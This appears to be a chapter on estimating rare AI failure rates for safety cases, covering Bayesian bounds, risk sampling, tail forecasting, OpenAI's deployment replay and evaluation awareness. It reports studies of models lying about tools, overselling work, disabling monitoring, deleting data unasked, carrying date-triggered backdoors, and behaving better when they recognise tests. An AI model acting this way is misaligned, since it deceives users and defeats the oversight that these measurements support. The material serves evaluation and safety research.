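An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests. Nobody can justify a full prior for a coding agent. The conservative version requires only one statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. It then fills in the rest of the prior in whatever way makes the conclusion weakest.

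Call the rate in that statement ε, the confidence in it θ, and the rate that the safety case needs b, where b is larger than ε. The weakest conclusion comes from a prior with only two possibilities. With probability θ the failure rate is exactly ε, the acceptable rate that makes a clean run least likely. Otherwise it is just above b, the unacceptable rate that makes a clean run most likely. For small rates, after n clean tests the odds that the failure rate is at most b are at least

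θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(b − ε))

Suppose b is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000. Then 10,000 clean tests multiply the odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5, whatever odds the developer started with.

| Confidence in ε before the tests | Confidence in b after 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 10% | 21% |

A developer who starts with 90% confidence passes 95% after 10,000 tests, a third of the number that the zero-failure bound would require. But most of that confidence existed before the first test, so a reviewer should examine the source of the 90% more closely than the test results. If the 90% comes from an earlier version's record with customers, the developer needs a separate argument that the new version is at least as safe.

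Clean tests also can't raise confidence in the rate that the prior evidence already supported. If b equals ε, the exponent is zero, so the odds don't change however many tests the agent passes. In the worst case, the true rate is only slightly above ε, and tests can't distinguish between the two.

### Testing risky cases more often

Most of the coding agent's tasks involve nothing worth deleting, so testing tasks in proportion to how often they occur wastes effort. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a better procedure for robots and other AI-controlled machines. Engineers find the conditions where failures are likely, concentrate their tests there, and weight each result by its density ratio to correct for the bias this introduces. They then certify the overall failure probability. Unlike a developer who reweights old tests, they chose the test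 distribution themselves, so they know how heavily they sampled each kind of case.

Suppose a filter flags 1% of the tasks in a log of five million as risky. People check all 50,000 flagged tasks and find no failures. The upper confidence bound on the failure rate among flagged tasks is 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000. Since flagged tasks are 1% of the traffic, they contribute at most 6 in 10 million to the overall failure rate.

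This doesn't yet cover failures that the filter missed. Recall is the share of all failures that the filter flags. If it is r, the overall bound is

0.01 × (3/50,000) / r

| Recall | Overall bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 6.3 in 10 million |
| 50% | 12 in 10 million |
| 10% | 60 in 10 million |
| 1% | 600 in 10 million |

If the filter has a recall of 95%, checking the 50,000 tasks it flags is almost as good as checking all five million. A filter that flags tasks at random has a recall of 1%, so the bound is the same as for 50,000 tasks drawn uniformly from the log.

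A developer who knows nothing about the filter's recall has to check unflagged tasks too. Suppose the developer checks *a* flagged tasks and *c* unflagged ones, 50,000 in all, and finds no failures. A 95% bound has to allow for up to three expected failures in the sample, and in the worst case they all belong to one group. The overall bound is therefore the larger of 0.01 × 3/*a* and 0.99 × 3/*c*. It is lowest, at 6 in 100,000, when *a* is 500 and *c* is 49,500, the same proportions as in the traffic. No split does better than a uniform sample, so all of the hundredfold improvement comes from the filter's recall.

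To measure the filter's recall, the developer needs a set of known failures. If the filter flags all of 59 independent failures, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 95%. Combining this with the 95% bound on flagged tasks leaves 90% confidence in the overall figure. The 59 failures also have to resemble the ones that customers will encounter, and the developer has to find them without using the filter. The same problem arises when calibrating an alarm on staged destructive commands. A filter built from past incidents will probably catch repeats of those incidents, but catching them is little evidence of its recall for new kinds of failure.

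Checking even a few unflagged tasks can reveal that the filter misses failures. If the developer checks 40,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged tasks, one failure among the unflagged tasks adds about 1 in 10,000 to the estimated failure rate, about 400 times as much as one among the flagged tasks.

OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes a more elaborate search that the company uses to find risky cases in chatbot conversations. LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful data for safety evaluation. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and a logistic classifier can score them with far less computation than a reasoning model needs to process whole conversations. Such a search can find more failures for the same effort. To estimate a failure rate from them, a developer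 also needs to know how likely the search was to select each conversation, and to sample some conversations that the classifier labels safe.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model can pass a test and still sometimes fail on the same requests. It might refuse a request once but give a harmful answer on one attempt in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use these small probabilities to forecast failures in much larger deployments.

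For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this from the probabilities that the model gives to each word. Otherwise, they sample many answers and count. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
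2. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts that the far end of this plot is nearly straight for many distributions.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

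A straight line on this plot means that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in 1,000 test queries the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 100 million, and the highest is 1 in 10,000. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the highest probability will be 1 in 100 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 10 among 100,000.

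Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each substance. In the main test, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that give a model its role) to see whether any would make Claude choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions.

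The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Error, extreme value method | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful answer | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 tests | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 tests | 20 times | 320 times |
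| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Share of system prompts that cause a misaligned choice | 11 times | 13,000 times |

The extreme value method outperformed the baseline on every measure, but some of its errors were very large. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful answer were within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been off by a typical factor of about 3,000 or more. The method leaned in the safer direction, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

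The harmful-answer forecasts in the table concern one specific sentence, but a real user could misuse many different answers. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test that sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer containing a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half 75% of the time. This suggests the method can work for broader behaviours, although an answer can contain a key term without being useful.

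These forecasts come without confidence bounds. If a safety case requires the chance of any harmful answer to stay below 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 1 in 2,000 gives little reassurance when the typical error is a factor of 20. The forecasts are better suited to deciding where to test more, or to warning that a deployed model is approaching its first failure. The researchers also used them to decide which of two models should write attacks on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, against 54% for always making the more common choice, and 79% of the time when the true difference was more than a hundredfold.

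Applying the method to the coding agent would take a lot of compute. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 sessions, and most tasks with a failure probability well below 1 in 100 would still show no failures. If fewer than ten tasks show any failures, there are too few scores to fit the line.

More recent work reduces the number of samples needed by applying importance sampling to the model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* samples from unsafe versions of a model to estimate the chance that the real model answers a given query harmfully. If an unsafe version gives a harmful answer in a fifth of attempts, and the real model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the real model's rate for those answers is 0.2/10,000, or 2 in 100,000. The developer can calculate the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer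 (the density ratio) exactly, because both models give a probability to every word. But the estimate will be too low if the real model fails in ways that the unsafe version almost never does.

### Failures the tests could not have produced

All these methods work only if the rare failures are of a kind the tests could have produced. Jones and colleagues draw their test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* assumes a larger number of agent runs. Doing the same with queries can account for dangerous queries becoming more common, but not for kinds of query the tests never included.

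*Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Before then, its elicitation probabilities could be zero on every ordinary query, leaving no near misses to extrapolate from. A filter based on past failures would have no basis for flagging its tasks. Conservative Bayesian inference would count each clean test as support for a low failure rate, although a model with this flaw would pass them all. A tester could fake the date, but would have to think of doing so and make the model believe it. There are also countless other possible triggers. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test creates the same problem.

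Hilton therefore hopes to estimate the probability of rare failures from a model's internal workings, without finding an input that causes one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with importance sampling on small language models of one to four layers. They used each method to estimate how often a model would produce a particular rare output on inputs from a precisely defined distribution. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the output, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity.

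## Forecasting language model behaviour by replaying real conversations

The coding agent's developer has to worry about input shift because its own staff wrote the 10,000 test tasks. If customers already use an earlier version of the agent, the developer can test the new version on tasks those customers gave the old one. Database migrations would then make up about 5% of the tests without anyone estimating their share, and few tasks would look staged.

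OpenAI has tried this with ChatGPT and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Sample real conversations with the current model at random. Keep each one up to a certain user message, and discard the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
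2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind, here a prompt that asks another model whether a reply shows the behaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

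In the earlier notation, P comes from the old conversations and Q from the conversations after release. The two can still differ, because people may bring new requests to a better model, but they should be much closer to each other than staff-written tasks are to customers' work.

### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before replying. They excluded business accounts, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore apply to ordinary consumer chat.

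The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 graded the replies.

The team compared replay with two other forecasting methods. The first used Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI evaluation made up of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The team converted its scores into forecasts by fitting them to past models' real rates of misbehaviour, which was possible for nine kinds of disallowed content. The second method used the previous model's rate as the forecast for the new model.

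For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered three hypotheses: that replay would beat the last-model forecast, that replay would beat Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. They first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the replay set-up and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

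### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may first want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common in the next model. For the nine kinds of disallowed content, there were 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. Replay got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, where it predicted no change because every model scored 0% for extremist content. Without the ties, replay was right on 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, both little better than guessing.

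Replay predicts whether a behaviour will become more or less common by comparing replays of the old model with replays of the new one. An error that affects both models equally cancels out in this comparison, but, as with robot simulators, it would still distort a forecast of the rate itself.

### Predicting the rates

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search.

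| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

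Some forecasts were very good, such as replay's correct prediction that lying about tools would triple. But replay also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, and it tripled instead, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Replay was wrong by more than a factor of two for five of the 20 behaviours, and it underestimated all five, which is the dangerous direction for a safety case. A developer can add a safety margin based on past forecast errors, but a margin wide enough for calculator hacking would make most of the other forecasts useless.

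Across all three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others and stay that way from model to model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The two methods also had the same median error, a factor of about 1.5. The largest error from reusing the old rates was a factor of about 5.

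The formal test reached a similar verdict. It scores a forecast p against an observed rate r, with lower scores being better:

score = −(r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p))

Replay scored better than the last-model forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the first hypothesis (p = 0.66). The average depends mostly on large errors on common behaviours. Replay did worse on fabricated facts by about as much as it did better on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the net difference.

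Williams and colleagues point out that replay beat the last-model forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by at least 1.5-fold. But the last-model forecast always predicts no change, so it is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold on those behaviours. A developer also can't tell before release which behaviours will change.

Replay scored better than Challenging Prompts on 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made before release, weren't significantly better than those of either alternative method (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

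The third hypothesis held up, since an audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. Any such behaviour is therefore limited to about 1 in 35,000 replies, if there are at most ten new kinds and the audit never misses one that appears ten times. The only evidence for the audit's sensitivity is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release, but it was fairly common in that model, so this is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer behaviours.

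### Separating the two sources of error

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team could also replay its own conversations with it. This separates the effect of input shift from the effect of poor environment fidelity:

real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate in replays of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate in replays of GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ forecast)

The first ratio compares the real product with the replay set-up, using the same model and the same kind of conversation, so it measures environment fidelity. The second keeps the model and the set-up fixed and changes only the conversations, so it measures input shift. The two ratios correspond to the last two terms in the earlier formula for D − M, expressed as ratios instead of differences.

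The largest errors came mainly from an imperfect replay environment. With a perfect one, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the real product's. They have since fixed this.

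OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this as good news, because engineers can improve a replay environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. That is probably right for models as similar as these, but the finding is weaker evidence about input shift after a larger change, such as giving a chatbot the ability to run commands.

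Before release, a developer can check the replay environment by replaying the current model on recent conversations and comparing the results with its real replies. For example, GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 replayed replies but in 56.0 per 100,000 real ones. The developer could then correct the forecast for a new model by multiplying its replayed rate by the ratio of the current model's real rate to its replayed rate. For GPT-5.4, this would have reduced the average error across nine kinds of disallowed content only slightly, from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4.

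For a typical behaviour, the real rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI changed its system prompts and other settings during these periods, so users' requests explain only part of the variation. The team suggests replaying the most recent conversations instead of a sample from the whole deployment.

### Whether a replay looks like a test

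Because the prefixes come from real users, a replay should give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by comparing real conversations and replays with traditional evaluations, including tests for scheming, coding benchmarks and a mathematics exam. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then judged the results in three ways.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Traditional evaluations |
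|---|---|---|---|
| Judge classes the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It also misclassified some real conversations, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

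Similar rates don't prove that a model can't tell a replay from real use. The judge looked at one conversation at a time and decided whether it was a test, so it wasn't set up to find small differences between real and replayed conversations. Tools could cause such differences. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors make models suspect a test in both settings, and that this may explain why the rate is slightly lower in replays. How closely replays resemble real use matters only if recognising a test changes behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied this by comparing six models in evaluations and production.

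### Replaying agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder to set up because one task can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. Running the commands on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions, and GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn in the replays. The tool simulator had access to four things:

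- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command and reproduce failures such as a service being down
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

GPT-5.4 then saw each real final turn beside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of this help, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated turn for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would give. In replays of GPT-5.4's own sessions using GPT-5.4, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to the real ones.

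OpenAI has since used the method on newer models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and the simulated turns have been somewhat easier to spot. The judge picked them 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The judge's choices may partly reflect differences between the models that wrote the two turns, so these figures don't measure the tool simulator alone.

Replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI reports that monitoring of real internal use found increases of a similar size. This supports using the method for agents, although some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which makes the forecast easier than one based only on an older model's sessions.

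OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of replaying 54,218 Codex tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's for serious misalignment, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. If the flags are independent, Astra's true rate is about 30% to 70% lower than Sol's. At Astra's rate of about 6 in 10,000, a developer whose customers submit 50,000 similar tasks a week would still see about 31 flagged sessions in that time.

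These replays looked less like real use to the model than the chat replays did. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, which may explain part of the difference. When OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Those tasks may still include some where a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

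### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their chats. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which model would misbehave less.

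Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors in forecasts based on WildChat were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task is complete, than for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles an agent's work.

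Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 look for misaligned behaviour. For 11 of the models, they compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that both methods mostly measure common faults such as overconfidence. The study had rates from real use only for OpenAI's models, so neither ranking shows how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use.

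### What a replay leaves out

The replay usually stops after one reply, because the user's next message responded to the old model's answer and may not fit the new one. This means it misses problems that build up as a user and the new model react to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but it might for agents that work with a user for days.

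A check after release also can't detect what the graders miss. If a grader catches only half of all fabricated facts, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, so the forecast will look correct. Several of the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, so the same graders may miss more of Astra's.

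OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even if a behaviour never appears in 200,000 replays, the upper confidence bound on its rate is still 1.5 in 100,000. Lowering this bound requires more replays or the corrected sampling of risky cases.

Past conversations also can't show how people will use a model for something new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the example of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

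Replaying older models' sessions might not have helped much, because those models tended to stop when they hit an obstacle. Their sessions would therefore contain few of the situations that arise only when a model keeps going. For a new kind of use, a developer may have to start with a small, closely monitored release, which also provides sessions to replay later.

### Field rates from outside the developer

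Researchers outside the AI companies can also measure misbehaviour directly if users share their sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that analyses AI agents. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model checked each session for overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task complete, and for weakening monitoring or review without permission. It rated a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as pushing unreviewed code into a live product.

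| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The SWE-chat rates are much higher than the 0.06% of replayed tasks in which OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of serious misbehaviour, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's replays were too optimistic. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

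The difference between the two columns is more useful for a transfer argument. With the same judge and definitions, severe overselling was roughly 20 times as common in the public sessions as in Transluce's own. The data can't show how much of this difference comes from the models, the users or the tasks. But a developer that measured only its own staff's sessions, as OpenAI did in its Codex replays, could badly underestimate the rate among customers.

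## When a model behaves differently because it recognises a test

Input shift and poor environment fidelity would make test results misleading even for a coding agent that could not detect the test. Evaluation awareness causes a different kind of error, because the agent detects the difference between the sandbox and a customer's machine and changes its behaviour in response.

When only the mix of tasks changes, the size of that change limits the gap between test and deployment results. A sign that reveals a test can cause a much larger gap, even if it looks trivial. For example, the invented company names in the test repositories don't affect whether a command is safe, and a person might not notice them. But if the agent is careful only when it sees one, it can behave differently in deployment on every task.

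This problem is growing. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers they think evaluators expect.

### Awareness and its effect

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Let a be the share of tests that the coding agent recognises, A its failure rate on those tests, and U its failure rate on tests that it takes for real work. Its overall failure rate in tests is then

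T = aA + (1 − a)U

If the test tasks otherwise match customers' tasks, and the agent never mistakes real work for a test, its failure rate in deployment is U. The gap is

D − T = a(U − A)

The gap is the share of tests recognised multiplied by the effect of recognising one. It is zero if an agent recognises every test but behaves the same way, and at most 5 percentage points if the agent recognises 5% of tests, however strongly it reacts. The effect can also be negative, which makes the agent look worse in tests than it is.

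A clean test record provides information about U only through the tests that the agent mistakes for real work. If the agent recognises a fraction a of 10,000 clean tests, the upper confidence bound on U is about 3/(10,000 × (1 − a)). The bound is 0.03% if the agent recognises none of the tests and 0.3% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises 99.9%, only ten tests are informative, and the bound rises to about 30%.

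### OpenAI's comparison of evaluations and production

Few studies compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen did so for six models, using long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. They matched the evaluations with decisions in real use that depended on a similar distinction, and defined the gap as the difference between the two success rates.

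All six models did worse in the evaluations than in production, some of them substantially. This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave well only when they suspect they are being tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the evaluation measured. For example, an agent that meets a permission warning might decide that the test measures persistence and keep going, although the evaluators wanted it to stop.

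A test and a real task can involve the same kind of choice but differ in difficulty. Evaluators tend to write hard cases, while many warnings in real work are easy to obey. Some of the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment may therefore come from this difference in difficulty, rather than from the model recognising a test.

Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct objective shifted the rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect one shifted the rate substantially in the other. These experiments show that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour, but they do not show that these beliefs account for the whole gap.

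The bare statement may have changed so little for one of two reasons. Recognising a test may not matter to these models unless they also form a view of what it measures. Or they may already have recognised most of the evaluations, so the statement hardly raised *a*. In the second case, an experiment that adds such a statement would find almost no effect even if recognising a test had a large effect on behaviour.

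For these six models, a safety case based on the evaluations would have overestimated the failure rate, which is the safer error. But a developer can't count on that for the next model. If a model correctly guesses an evaluation's objective and behaves well only for that reason, the evaluation will underestimate its failure rate. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and deployment directly.

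### One added line and Claude Fable 5.2

Another November experiment found a large effect from simply telling a model that it was in a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a honeypot, a test scenario that tempts a model to misbehave. Both models sometimes took a forbidden shortcut on the task. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

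| Model | Shortcuts without the line | Shortcuts with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected Fable 5.1 but cut Fable 5.2's rate to about a fifth. The true effect of recognition may be larger still, because Fable 5.2 could have recognised some of the tests without the line. If it had recognised half of them, and all of them with the line, its shortcut rate on unrecognised tests would have been 61%. (Half of 61% plus half of 7% is 34%.)

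The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The same post also shows how recognition could mislead someone comparing models. Across a benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, so Fable 5.2 looked more honest. But it also cheated on peralice's control task, an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. Overall, peralice judged that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, most of the improvement was limited to tasks the model could recognise as honeypots.

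The grader was also hard to check. At first, peralice took several flagged runs for false alarms because Fable 5.2 described its solutions as legitimate, but later found that the numbers in the code differed from those in the description in ways that mattered. A reviewer who relied on the description would have counted those runs as honest.

### What a 43% awareness score says about behaviour

Anthropic measures awareness on a larger scale by examining its models' internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In automated behavioural audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reads each transcript together with the model's internal states. A judge then scores the transcript for awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete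 choice it made.

Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness reduces its confidence in the model's safety. cheema objects that the company's system card (its published report on the model) gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour, and that its wording is too unclear to establish how common awareness was.

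Both objections seem right. The score combines awareness with its effect, so it measures neither a nor U − A. A transcript in which the model recognised the test but didn't act on it scores below 6, so Mythos 5.2 may have recognised more than 43% of the audits. A "concrete choice" could be refusing a harmful request or remarking that the scenario looks artificial.

Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of audits and recognising the test influenced its behaviour in 43%. If recognition had prevented misbehaviour in all 43%, the misbehaviour rate without it would have been 44%. If recognition had caused all the misbehaviour, perhaps because the model saw no real victim, the rate without it would have been zero. The 43% score is compatible with any rate in between. To narrow that range, Anthropic would have to rerun the audits with the model's awareness raised or lowered and compare the results.

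### Changing what a model believes

The simplest intervention is to add a statement to the prompt, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and as peralice did. This takes little effort, but the model may disbelieve the statement or react to its oddness. peralice notes that the added line was obvious and unlike anything a model would normally encounter.

A second method changes the model's internal state. Researchers collect the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, from cases where it treats the situation as a test and cases where it doesn't. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe identifies a direction in the activations that corresponds to awareness of being tested. Researchers can then add or subtract that direction while the model runs to raise or lower this awareness without changing the prompt.

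*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* used this method on several open-weight models, whose internal states anyone can inspect. Test awareness significantly changed their behaviour on safety tasks, but the changes differed between models. The paper raises the concern that a model may comply with a harmful request more readily if it thinks that nothing real is at stake. A direction that separates tests from real use may also carry other information, such as how formal the text is, so researchers need to check that pushing the activations in an unrelated direction has no similar effect.

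A third method trains different beliefs into copies of the same model. In *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 describes such a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. In the other copy's documents, the leaders valued finishing the task but the grader rewarded honesty.

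Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file, although they couldn't finish the task without editing it. For a late training version of OpenAI's o3, the copy that expected a reward for finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that expected a reward for honesty. In each case the leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the model was following the grader. The researchers put the beliefs into documents because stating them in the prompt might have revealed that this was a test.

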